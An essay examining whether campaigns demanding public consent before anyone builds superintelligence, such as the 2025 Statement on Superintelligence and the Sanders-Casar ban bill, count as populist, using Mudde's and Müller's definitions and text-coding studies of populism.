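# Are demands for public consent to superintelligence populist?

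## The demand for public consent and the charge of populism

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since late 2025, various campaign groups, politicians and writers have argued that nobody should build it without broad public support, and that a handful of technology companies should not decide humanity's future by themselves. They ask for "buy-in", "permission" or "a say", and "public consent" here covers all three. "The consent campaigns" means everyone who makes this demand, although they share no organization and some have little in common beyond the demand itself.

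Some commentators describe demands for public consent to superintelligence as populist. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster and under fewer restrictions, complain that safety advocates are an unelected elite. Each camp presents itself as standing up to a powerful minority, so it is reasonable to hold both to the same tests.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known version of the demand is a single sentence in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from new technology. The signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until two things exist: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so neither scientific consensus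 nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the prohibition.

The text does not explain how anyone would establish that buy-in exists. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or several years of favorable polling, and it is unclear which public counts. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, says the vagueness was deliberate. In a debate that the podcast host Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark compared the Statement to early calls for a law against child pornography. In his account, people first agreed that they wanted some kind of ban, and that agreement gave experts a reason to argue about ages and definitions.

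Even the institute's own material defines superintelligence in slightly different ways. The preamble to the Statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". The release's web page is now dated 27 March 2026, but the campaign began on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

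The range of signatories is unusual for an open letter. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent American conservative media figures. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Other signatories include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

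Most of the signatures came quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 shortly after the launch. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The latest total is 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is a large number for an open letter, but it is a very small share of the public. The list is good evidence of how broad the coalition is, but it cannot substitute for the public buy-in that the signatories themselves require.

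Two shorter-lived efforts came before the 2025 Statement. In March 2023 the same institute asked AI developers to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman and other company heads signed the May sentence, which committed them to no particular policy. According to the Center for AI Safety, the 2025 Statement combines the two approaches, recording a shared opinion about the danger and asking for action. The buy-in clause, which makes public agreement a condition of going ahead, had no equivalent in either 2023 letter, and it is the reason the question of populism arises.

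### Four other texts

Other people have made the demand at greater length, and often with more heat:

- Bernie Sanders's speeches: the independent senator from Vermont asked for a moratorium on new AI data centers to "give democracy a chance to catch up", as Sanders (2026) put it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech of 25 February, and returned to the subject in early December.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would outlaw superintelligence permanently.
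- "The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence": an essay of September 2026 by the philosopher Émile Torres, published as Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, in which Torres calls building the technology without the people's permission a form of tyranny.
- Jim Hightower's column of 22 October 2026: Hightower (2026), in *Beware*, a short piece by a veteran activist, asks when "We The People" elected a group of billionaires to decide humanity's future.

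The bill is an odd member of this group because its official summary includes no condition about public consent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary from Sanders and Casar, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Under a permanent ban, the public could consent to superintelligence only by persuading a later Congress to repeal the law. The language of consent appears in the politicians' remarks about the bill. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator says that humanity's future cannot rest with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that the people of America and the world must determine it.

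The bill also covers more systems than the Statement. Sanders and Casar count as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI could match human performance while falling well short of greatly outperforming everyone at nearly everything. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still a sign of how far the idea has spread. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

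### Who makes the charge

The technology writer Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, defined "AI populism" in April, just after two attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Sun describes a worldview that treats AI as more than a normal technology and "as an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it believe that "out-of-touch billionaires" manufactured AI and are pushing it onto an unwilling public, for ends such as layoffs and surveillance. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless cars save some lives. Sun applies the term to neighbors who fight data centers, artists who hunt for signs of AI in each other's work, and, at the extreme, the people who attacked Altman's house, as well as to the more civil policy campaigns that Sun had watched take shape in Washington.

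Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objected the next day that Sun's definition puts a 20-year-old who throws a firebomb in the same movement as residents who attend zoning meetings. It also puts Karpf in the same movement as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Karpf thinks the two main groups, opponents of data centers and people around Yudkowsky, have "practically nothing in common" except that both cause trouble for the AI industry. He says the opponents of data centers distrust corporate power and believe in participatory democracy, while people around Yudkowsky had recently held a protest in favor of billionaires.

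Karpf saw something similar in 2016 and 2017, when researchers discussed Donald Trump as a populist. The word was comfortable because it also applied to Bernie Sanders, so using it didn't sound partisan. Karpf thinks this delayed a plainer conversation about authoritarianism.

Karpf is right that the definition is too broad. The claim that the groups share almost nothing is harder to defend, at least for the consent campaigns. Six months before this exchange, people who fear extinction and people who fear a concentration of wealth and power had signed the same one-sentence statement about superintelligence, so they shared one demand, whatever their other differences.

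Sun was describing a public mood, though, and wrote nothing about the buy-in condition. Other writers also apply the word to the public mood. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on AI and public opinion, describes "a textbook setup for a populist backlash", citing as evidence that people dislike the companies, want regulation and doubt that they will get it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write, a contributor asked *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* and assumed that a populist movement was under way with or without safety advocates.

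Critics of the Statement have rarely called it populist. Most of their objections are practical. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Tegmark in the debate Shapira hosted that no legislature could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems, such as one that solves hard mathematics and threatens nobody. He added that researchers cannot show a system to be safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would hand the work to one specially licensed group, perhaps a global cartel of governments. He also predicted that unions and other interests would use any licensing body to block AI that displaces jobs. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and dismissed the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a Western ban would move the research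 to China, to rogue states and to criminals.

Ball came nearest to the charge in the closing minutes of the debate. Tegmark had said that America was founded to be run by the people, and Ball replied that the founders were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse" and wanted deliberative bodies to balance it. Distrust of unfiltered majorities is a common reason for disliking populism, but Ball was explaining why new laws should be hard to pass, and that argument would count against any popular bill. There is also some evidence that Ball never objected to public buy-in. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Ball says that a text that said only "we shouldn't do this ever" would have drawn no protest, and that the problem was the "until proven safe" part.

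A commenter on Zvi's post attacked the condition more directly. The commenter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two requirements, described public resistance to new inventions as moral panic, and suspected that the condition was an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. This is a serious objection to giving the public a veto, but a demand can set an impossible standard without being populist, because populism concerns how a speaker talks about the people and their opponents.

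Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who defended the Statement, recalled colleagues saying that the company had to sell the public on human-level AI or people would get angry and stop it. If his recollection is accurate, some of the people building AI already thought that they needed public consent in practice. They differed from the campaigners over whether to win it before building the technology or while building it.

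### Why the definition matters

In everyday politics, people mostly apply the word "populist" to others. It suggests that a speaker flatters the crowd and offers it easy answers and someone to blame, and critics can use it to avoid addressing whether the complaint is true. Karpf expects the industry's lobbyists to use "AI populism" this way against people who object to data centers. Sun's purpose was less hostile, since Sun thinks the backlash has real causes and wants a "grand bargain" that shares out the gains from AI. But Sun's essay opens with a firebomb, so the label still doesn't look neutral.

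Some campaigners embrace the populist label. Hightower promises "true populism" in his newsletter, and Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, recall an interview in which Casar urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people. But self-description doesn't settle much, since a speaker who rejects the label may still deserve it, and one who accepts it may mean something very broad. Hightower explains true populism as the notion that everybody does better when everybody does better, which most social democrats and many conservatives would accept.

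A definition of populism can help answer the question only if it applies to some critics of the AI companies and not to others. If populism meant no more than speaking for the public against a powerful minority, it would include the campaign for women's suffrage, most antitrust cases, and the accelerationists' own complaint about unelected safety advocates. Demands for public consent would then count as populist whatever the evidence showed. Sun's definition partly has this problem. Anyone who says that companies are forcing AI on an unwilling public comes close to meeting it, even if the public is unwilling and the companies did not ask. Political theorists have proposed several distinguishing features, such as the belief that a pure people with a single will faces a corrupt elite, and a reader can check whether a given text contains that belief.

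The texts are also the right things to test because supporters of a movement differ in their motives and claims. Tegmark says that the first signatories had very different reasons: Mullen saw a loss of control over AI as a threat to national security, others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says in the press release that the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense, only a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presents it as an unequivocal global ban and calls superintelligence a goal set by "a privileged few". Tegmark, arguing for the Statement on Shapira's podcast, spoke of "a small fringe group from Silicon Valley" that wants to build aliens. Neither phrase has a counterpart in the Statement,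 whose two conditions include no villain.

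## How political theorists define and measure populism

Most political scientists who study populism would not call a phrase such as "a privileged few" populist just because it expresses hostility to a powerful minority, though many people would. In 2004 the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde proposed what is now the most widely used definition, and he and Rovira Kaltwasser restated it almost word for word in *Populism* (2017). They define populism as a thin-centered ideology that divides society into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should carry out the people's general will. Scholars call this the ideational definition because it defines populism as a set of ideas.

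Some scholars instead see populism as a leader's strategy or as a political style, and followers of Ernesto Laclau see it as a way of uniting people who have different unmet demands. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser describe their own approach as "far from hegemonic". Its practical advantage is that it applies to any text, whether or not the author leads a party.

### The ideational definition, part by part

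"Thin-centered" means that populism contains only a few ideas. The belief that the people are good and the elite is bad doesn't determine a tax policy, so populists borrow the rest from fuller ideologies such as socialism or nationalism. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser point to Alberto Fujimori, who combined populism with free-market economics in Peru in the 1990s, and to Hugo Chávez, who combined it with radical left-wing policies in Venezuela a decade later. A writer can call for a ban, a new tax or less regulation with or without populist ideas, so the policy in a text is poor evidence of populism.

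"The people" has three common meanings: the sovereign, from whom political authority comes; the common people, who lack money or status; and the nation. Populists usually mix these meanings, and they describe the people as morally good and as a single body with the same interests and values. Mentioning "the people" without those two claims is very weak evidence of populism, since the United States Constitution also opens with the phrase.

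Populists treat most people who hold leading positions in politics, business, the media and the arts as a single corrupt elite that works against the people. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser insist that the division between the people and the elite is "moral and not situational", meaning that wealth or office doesn't by itself make someone part of the elite. The Austrian Freedom Party, for example, regularly attacked "the media" for defending the elite but made an exception for the *Kronen Zeitung*, a tabloid that almost one in five Austrians read. The paper was as powerful as any in the country, but it supported the party, which considered it a true voice of the people.

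The same reasoning explains how populists can stay populist after they win an election. As president, Chávez still attacked an elite that he said held the real power behind the scenes. According to a University of Oslo guide to the concept, socialists set two groups against each other because of their different economic positions, while populists do so because one group is supposedly pure and authentic and the other is not.

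A politician can be a populist even if their accusations against the elite are true. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser mention that Chávez blamed the economic elite for frustrating his plans and that Alexis Tsipras, as Greek prime minister, accused oligarchs and lobbyists of undermining his government. They add that both complaints had some basis. A false accusation of corruption also does not necessarily make someone a populist.

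The term "general will" comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who used it for what the people want as a community when they legislate for their common interest. He distinguished it from "the will of all", which is the sum of what individuals want at a given moment. Populists assume that a general will exists and that ordinary common sense is enough to discover it. Chávez, for example, said in his 2007 inaugural address that individuals can err but the people cannot, because "its judgment is pure, its will is strong". If that were so, politicians would have little to deliberate about, and anyone who disagreed would be either mistaken or disloyal.

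Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser argue that populism can help democracy by giving a voice to people whom the established parties ignore, and can harm it by weakening courts, a free press and the protection of minorities. It can also lead to moralized politics, in which each side sees a struggle between good and evil and treats compromise as betrayal. So classifying a text as populist would not show that its demand is wrong.

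### Elitism and pluralism

Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser name elitism as one of two opposites of populism. Like populists, elitists divide society into a good camp and a bad one, but they see the people as dishonest, vulgar and dangerous, and the elite as superior in morals, culture and intellect. Some elitists reject democracy altogether, as the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco did, while others accept a limited form of it.

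The other opposite is pluralism. Pluralists reject the division into two camps, since they see many overlapping groups with different interests and ideas. They want politics to proceed by compromise and society to have many centers of power, so that no single group can impose its will on the rest. A pluralist can therefore object to a powerful minority as strongly as a populist does, but would object just as much if the minority holding all the power were virtuous or spoke for the majority.

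Most political arguments, at least in democracies, are closer to pluralism than to populism or elitism. Critics of an elite and their opponents may therefore both be pluralists who disagree about where power has accumulated, rather than populists and elitists.

### Müller's narrower test

In *What Is Populism?* (2016), the Princeton political theorist Jan-Werner Müller also describes populism as setting a morally pure and unified people against a corrupt elite, and he also considers such a people fictional. But he thinks criticism of elites has received too much attention. He argues that it is necessary for populism but not sufficient, since nearly every American presidential candidate runs "against Washington".

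Müller considers anti-pluralism the decisive feature of populism. Populists claim that they alone represent the real people, so their opponents are illegitimate. In Müller's example, the Occupy Wall Street protesters who said "We are the 99 percent" in 2011 admitted that the other 1 percent belong to the same country, whereas a populist implies "We are the 100 percent" and that anyone left over does not properly belong to the people. Müller also argues that fighting for the plebs, the common people of ancient Rome, did not make someone a populist, but claiming that only the plebs were the Roman people would have.

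The populist's claim to be the people's only true representative is moral, and evidence cannot refute it. An ordinary politician who loses an election can admit to having misjudged what the people want, but a populist has to explain why the people did not vote for their only true representative, and usually concludes that something corrupted the result. Viktor Orbán declared after losing the 2002 Hungarian election that "the nation cannot be in opposition". Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing candidate who lost the Mexican presidential election in 2006, said that "the victory of the right is morally impossible". Winners can make the claim too. Nigel Farage called the Brexit vote a "victory for real people", which implied that the 48 percent who voted the other way were not real people.

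Anti-pluralism alone does not make someone a populist. Müller notes that Leninists and intolerant religious movements also reject pluralism, but they do not believe that the people are pure and unerring. Leninists think a party has to lead the people because it understands history better than they do. Someone who says that only one enlightened group may decide is anti-pluralist but not populist.

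Bernie Sanders is not a populist by this test, though he is commonly called one. Müller said so in an interview with Jonny Thakkar in early 2025, explaining that Sanders makes concrete criticisms of oligarchy and has never said that a person who works on Wall Street is not a real American. The interview took place well before the 2026 speeches about superintelligence, so it cannot settle how to classify them. To classify them as populist under this test, a reader would have to find where Sanders excludes somebody from the people.

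Marco d'Eramo, reviewing Müller's book in *New Left Review* (*They, the People*), complains that writers on populism, Müller included, offer no robust definition of it and concentrate on the threats it poses. This seems unfair to Müller, who does offer a criterion and applies it to both the left and the right. But someone who starts by looking for a danger to democracy is likely to end up with a definition under which populism is dangerous.

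Müller's test is also harder to apply to essays and petitions, because he had parties and leaders in mind. A presidential candidate claims to represent people as part of the job. Someone who writes an essay or a petition may not claim to represent anyone, and so would easily avoid being classed as populist. Müller partly allows for this by saying that populists often imply, rather than state, that they alone represent the people. But the more a reader relies on implication, the more the reader's own sympathies can affect the judgment.

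### An example from a city council

An invented example shows where the two definitions differ. A city council plans to sell its waterworks to a private company, and a campaigner gives a speech against the sale. The speech starts mildly, and each line adds to those before it.

| The campaigner's words | Ideational definition | Müller's test |
|---|---|---|
| "The council should not sell the waterworks until the residents have voted." | Not populist | Not populist |
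| "Five officials and a water company should not decide this among themselves." | Not populist | Not populist |
| "They are corrupt, and they despise the people who drink the water." | Not populist | Not populist |
| "The residents are decent and of one mind, and the council's only job is to carry out their will." | Populist | Not populist |
| "Only our movement speaks for this city. Anyone who wants the sale does not belong here." | Populist | Populist |

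The first line rests on popular sovereignty, the principle that political authority comes from the people. Most theories of democracy share this principle, populist or not. The second line is a complaint about who holds power, and it would make sense even if the five officials were morally faultless. In the third line, the campaigner condemns the elite as morally corrupt, which is one part of the ideational definition. But nothing so far implies that the residents agree with one another. Some may want lower bills and others new pipes, and the vote the campaigner asks for would be a way to find out what they want.

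The fourth line removes that possibility by presenting the residents as pure and unitary and leaving the council nothing to do except obey. The speech now contains every part of the ideational definition. Müller would still want to know whether the campaigner accepts that other people may also speak for the city, and the fifth line makes this clear.

A council member who opposed the campaigner could make a different mistake, elitism, by replying that the residents are too stupid and selfish to be trusted with a vote. One who instead offered to lease the waterworks for ten years, with capped prices and seats on the board for residents, would be acting as a pluralist.

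Real speeches are less orderly than this one. Speakers put the fifth line before the first, or say the third forcefully and only hint at the fourth. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of each part a text must contain, and how to treat a text in which one part is strong and another is almost missing.

### Why the parts must occur together

In *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020) examined surveys that measure populist attitudes among voters. Most scholars in the field say that an attitude is populist only when all of its parts are present at once. Yet most of their studies score each part and take the average. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen explain that this is a mistake because a high score on one part then makes up for a low score on another.

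Suppose that a reader scores a speech from 0 to 1 on each part of the ideational definition. The speaker denounces a corrupt elite (0.9) and demands that politics carry out the people's will (0.9), but freely admits that the people disagree among themselves, so the score for a unitary people is 0.1. These numbers are invented. The two ways of combining them are:

- Average: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63
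- Minimum: the lowest of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.1

The speech is hardly populist by the definition, because one of the required parts is nearly absent, yet its average score makes it look fairly populist. The minimum score gives the right result, since a text can be no more populist than its weakest part allows. Researchers who prefer a yes-or-no answer can instead set a threshold for every part, and this speech would fail at a threshold of, say, 0.5.

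The choice of rule also changes results with real data. Wuttke and colleagues calculated both kinds of score from the same survey answers. The correlation between the scores, which would be 1 if the two rules agreed completely, was 0.89 in a German survey of 13,563 people. With a different questionnaire, it fell to 0.64 in the United States and 0.39 in France. The averages were also misleading about causes. People with high average scores had little trust in parties, parliament and government, but this was largely because hostility to elites goes with distrust, which researchers had known for decades.

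A reader of political texts can easily make the same error. Angry passages about billionaires or bureaucrats are vivid and easy to find, and an angry enough text can seem populist even if its author never suggests that the people are of one mind. Wuttke and colleagues say their argument also applies to how parties communicate.

The minimum is the right rule only if no part can substitute for another, and Wuttke and colleagues accept that researchers who disagree may choose a softer rule, such as the geometric mean. This multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives 0.43 here. The minimum also depends entirely on the lowest-scoring part, even if that part is the hardest to judge. If a second reader gave the speech 0.5 for a unitary people, the minimum would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, while the average would rise only from 0.63 to 0.77.

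In *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power*, Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino (2021) used survey data from 30 countries to examine questionnaires that count people as populist only if they meet every part of the definition. As the title indicates, these questionnaires miss many supporters of governing populists, probably because such voters have less reason to denounce politicians once their own are in office. For texts, this means checking whether a speaker with allies in government has found another elite to attack, as Chávez did.

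### How researchers code texts

Coding a text means assigning it to categories according to written rules, so that a second person could repeat the coding. To measure populism, researchers code either whole texts or small pieces of them.

The American political scientist Kirk Hawkins developed holistic grading, the best-known method for measuring populism in whole speeches. A trained coder reads an entire speech and gives it a single grade of 0 for little or no populism, 1 for a mixed speech, or 2 for a strongly populist one. The coder can consider tone and context, and can notice that "they" in one paragraph refers to the bankers in another. But a single grade doesn't show which part of the definition the coder found, and critics say that coders don't agree with each other reliably enough.

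Other researchers label each sentence of a text separately. The usual labels are anti-elitism, for negative references to elites, and people-centrism, for positive references to the people. In *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag*, Erhard, Hanke and colleagues (2023) applied these labels to 8,795 sentences from the German parliament. In line with the ideational definition, they also required a sentence's language to be moralizing. To rank politicians, they multiplied the average scores for the two labels, so a politician needed both anti-elitism and people-centrism to score above zero.

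Five trained coders read every sentence, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.41 for anti-elitism and only 0.24 for people-centrism, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The condition about moralizing language was particularly hard to apply. Other scholars had already objected that morality is too vague and broad to be part of the definition. Erhard and colleagues reply that moral language is only one requirement among several, so it cannot make a text populist by itself. This answers the objection that the criterion is too broad, but their coders' disagreements suggest that it is vague.

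Erhard and colleagues then accepted a label if even one of the five coders had applied it, and trained a language model on the results. The model applies the labels broadly. For example, it rates "The opposition is already on an intellectual summer break" as almost certainly anti-elitist, though the sentence accuses nobody of corruption and most people would call it an ordinary parliamentary insult.

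### The study of Donald Trump's speeches

In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2025) studied speeches by Donald Trump, whom researchers widely regard as populist. They collected 70 speeches from June 2016 to January 2017, containing 15,025 sentences. Four politics students at Yale labeled the sentences after training with an expert. On a trial set that all four labeled, their agreement was 0.75 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, much higher than in the German study.

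The students labeled 92.6% of the sentences neutral, 5.5% anti-elitist and 3.4% people-centric. The counts imply that 228 sentences, about 1.5% of the total, received both of the last two labels, and only these count as fully populist under the study's rules. Fully populist sentences are therefore rare even in the speeches of a typical populist. Chalkidis and colleagues warn that someone still has to read the speeches to judge whether the few populist sentences set the tone for the rest.

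The researchers next trained several language models on the first 56 speeches to do the students' work, and tested them on the last 14. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses sentences that deserve a label or labels sentences that do not. The best model was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. It scored 0.66 for anti-elitism and 0.60 for people-centrism. The neutral sentences, which are easy to label, raised its average across the three labels to 0.746. A simple program that relied on key words and phrases averaged 0.63, so much of the task is recognizing expressions such as "rigged", "special interests" and "the American people".

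When the expert relabeled the test speeches, RoBERTa's labels matched the expert's better than the students' did, at 0.800 against 0.737. RoBERTa had learned to recognize Trump's populism, but its score fell to 0.508 on six speeches by European politicians. General-purpose models from the spring of 2025 performed better on the European speeches, but without examples they applied the populist labels far too often to Trump's. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the older models' scores don't show how well AI could do the task now.

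Chalkidis and colleagues also ran RoBERTa on 713 of Trump's speeches from 2015 to 2025 and gave each one a populism score. The average was 1.67 in the 2016 primaries, 6.30 in that year's general election, 2.44 in the 2020 campaign and 1.50 in the 2024 campaign. They take this as evidence that Trump used populism strategically and that it is better to measure degrees of populism in speeches than to sort politicians into populists and non-populists. The size of the decline is uncertain, since a model trained on speeches from 2016 might fail to detect new phrases in 2024. But the advice is sound, because the same person can give a populist speech one month and an ordinary one the next.

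Sentence counts are of little use for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is one sentence long. The labels also cover less than the definitions do. A coder can mark a sentence as people-centric because it praises ordinary people, even if the speaker never suggests that they all want the same thing. The German model labelled a sentence about making policy for people's concrete problems as people-centric. Neither study has a separate label for the claim to be the people's only representative, which Müller considers decisive. For short texts, and for texts on subjects that no model has been trained on, it is better to read the whole text and look for the words that express each idea.

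### Four questions to ask of a text

Together, the two definitions give a reader four questions to ask about a text. The text is populist in the ideational sense only if the answer to each of the first three is yes. Müller's definition also requires a yes to the fourth.

1. Is there a corrupt elite? The author must condemn a powerful minority as morally bad. It is not enough to say that the minority has too much power, or that it is mistaken.
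2. Is there a unitary people? The author must treat the people as good and as having the same interests and values. A majority in an opinion poll is not a unitary people, because a poll also counts those who disagree.
3. Is there a general will? The author must hold that the people have a single will and that politics exists to carry it out.
4. Is there an exclusive claim to represent the people? The author must hold that one side alone speaks for them, so that its opponents are illegitimate or do not really belong.

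## Opposition to a few companies, and when it becomes moralized

Everyone in the consent campaigns objects to a powerful minority, so of the four questions, the one about a corrupt elite is most likely to have a yes answer based on their texts. The answer depends on what they hold against the AI companies. Most of them share an argument that requires no opinion about anyone's character. Some add such an opinion, and a few rely on it heavily.

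### The argument and its premises

A commentary on Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, gives the argument in a few lines. The companies leading the race to superintelligence are not democratic institutions, and competition, private ownership and profit drive their decisions. Yet they are building systems that could reorganize work, information and political power, and the people who will have to live with the results have not consented. In steps, the argument is:

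1. Building superintelligence would affect everyone.
2. A few companies are deciding whether and how to build it.
3. Those companies are not accountable to the people affected.
4. So they should not make the decision alone.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a moral principle that connects it to the premises. The usual candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in any decision that affects them. That is too strong. In 1974 the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice may change all four men's lives, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. A narrower principle is enough for the campaigns, namely that nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death, or of losing control over their lives, without being answerable to them. This wouldn't give the suitors a vote, and most people already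 accept something like it for nuclear power stations and new drugs.

The companies' own leaders have largely conceded that the decision whether to build superintelligence affects everyone. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But a decision not to build it would also affect everyone, including people with diseases that a superintelligence might cure, which is more awkward for the campaigns. The premise that everyone is affected therefore supports wide accountability for whoever makes the decision, including anyone with the power to veto it.

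The claim that a few companies are deciding is roughly right about who has the resources. *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy*, a 2026 Social Europe article by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, lists what advanced AI requires: enormous computing facilities, proprietary data, specialized chips and the leading models themselves. A small number of firms control all of these, and the cost of entry keeps others out. But "deciding" is less accurate if the firms are in a race, because each can choose whether to take part but not whether somebody builds superintelligence. Governments and investors also affect the outcome through what they permit, buy and fund.

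### Whether the companies are accountable

A defender of the companies can reply that they already answer to the law, markets and elected governments. People can sue a company that harms them, customers can leave it, and legislatures can forbid almost anything it does. On this view, Congress has not stopped the companies because voters have not elected a Congress that wants to, and the campaigners are complaining about a political argument they have so far lost.

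Some parts of this reply are stronger than others. Courts mostly act after the harm, which works for a faulty car but would not work for a disaster that left nobody able to sue. Markets give customers influence, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot would bear the same risk as someone who pays for one every month. Supervision inside the companies has a mixed record. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors responsible had left. In an April 2026 blog post, which The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) summarizes, Altman admitted that he had handled the dispute with the board badly.

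The appeal to elected governments is much stronger, since an act of Congress would bind every company in the United States. Fortunato answers that large technology firms also shape the rules meant to bind them, and that their decisions about access, pricing and deployment now resemble acts of government. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, an essay in a newsletter about work and class, cites a 2014 study in which economic elites had substantial influence on US policy and average citizens had little or none. Other researchers have disputed how much this shows, because rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues. A company that usually gets its way with lawmakers can also still lose an important vote.

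A harder problem is that Congress answers only to Americans. A voter in Kenya cannot punish a senator for what a California company does, although superintelligence would affect people in both countries. The same is true of carbon emissions and nuclear weapons. Few people think a country needs the whole world's permission to build a power plant, but few are satisfied with the existing arrangements for emissions or nuclear weapons.

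The premise about accountability therefore needs a qualification. The companies are accountable, but to too few of the people affected, and often too late to prevent the harm. This is still enough to support the modest conclusion that the companies should not decide alone. An ordinary regulator with the power to refuse a license would meet that demand. Requiring broad public support goes further, and campaigners who want it need a further argument.

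### Power without corruption

None of these premises is about the companies' morals. Even if the most honest and generous people alive ran every AI company, superintelligence would still affect everyone, a few companies would still make the decisions, and the voter in Kenya would still have no power over them.

Altman has made the complaint himself. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone outside the project would naturally ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me". In his April 2026 blog post, Altman wrote that no small group of companies should control AI and that the democratic system should stay in charge. He probably would not have endorsed the argument if it assumed that he was corrupt.

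The objection belongs to an old political tradition called republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when somebody else has arbitrary power over them, meaning the capacity to interfere in their choices without having to take their interests into account. A standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave still depends on that kindness continuing. Pettit later preferred the term "uncontrolled" power, which makes it clearer that the slave is unfree however the master behaves.

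Tegmark has objected to the companies' power on almost exactly these grounds. In a February 2026 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by saying that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". His objection was to people depending on a company's goodwill, not to the policy itself. He described the red lines at stake as overwhelmingly popular and wanted lawmakers to write them into law.

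The comparison with Pettit is imperfect because he writes mainly about interference in people's choices, and a company that takes a risk with everyone's lives isn't giving anybody orders. His theory fits better with the fear that whoever controls a superintelligence could control everyone else. Pettit also worries that majorities can dominate people, so he relies on courts, divided powers and the right to contest decisions as well as elections. A republican who objects to the companies' power could object just as firmly to a government agency, or a global majority, that took over that power without checks.

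### From the Statement to Hightower

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the least moralized of the main texts because it blames nobody. Its one sentence would apply equally to a university or a government laboratory that tried to build superintelligence.

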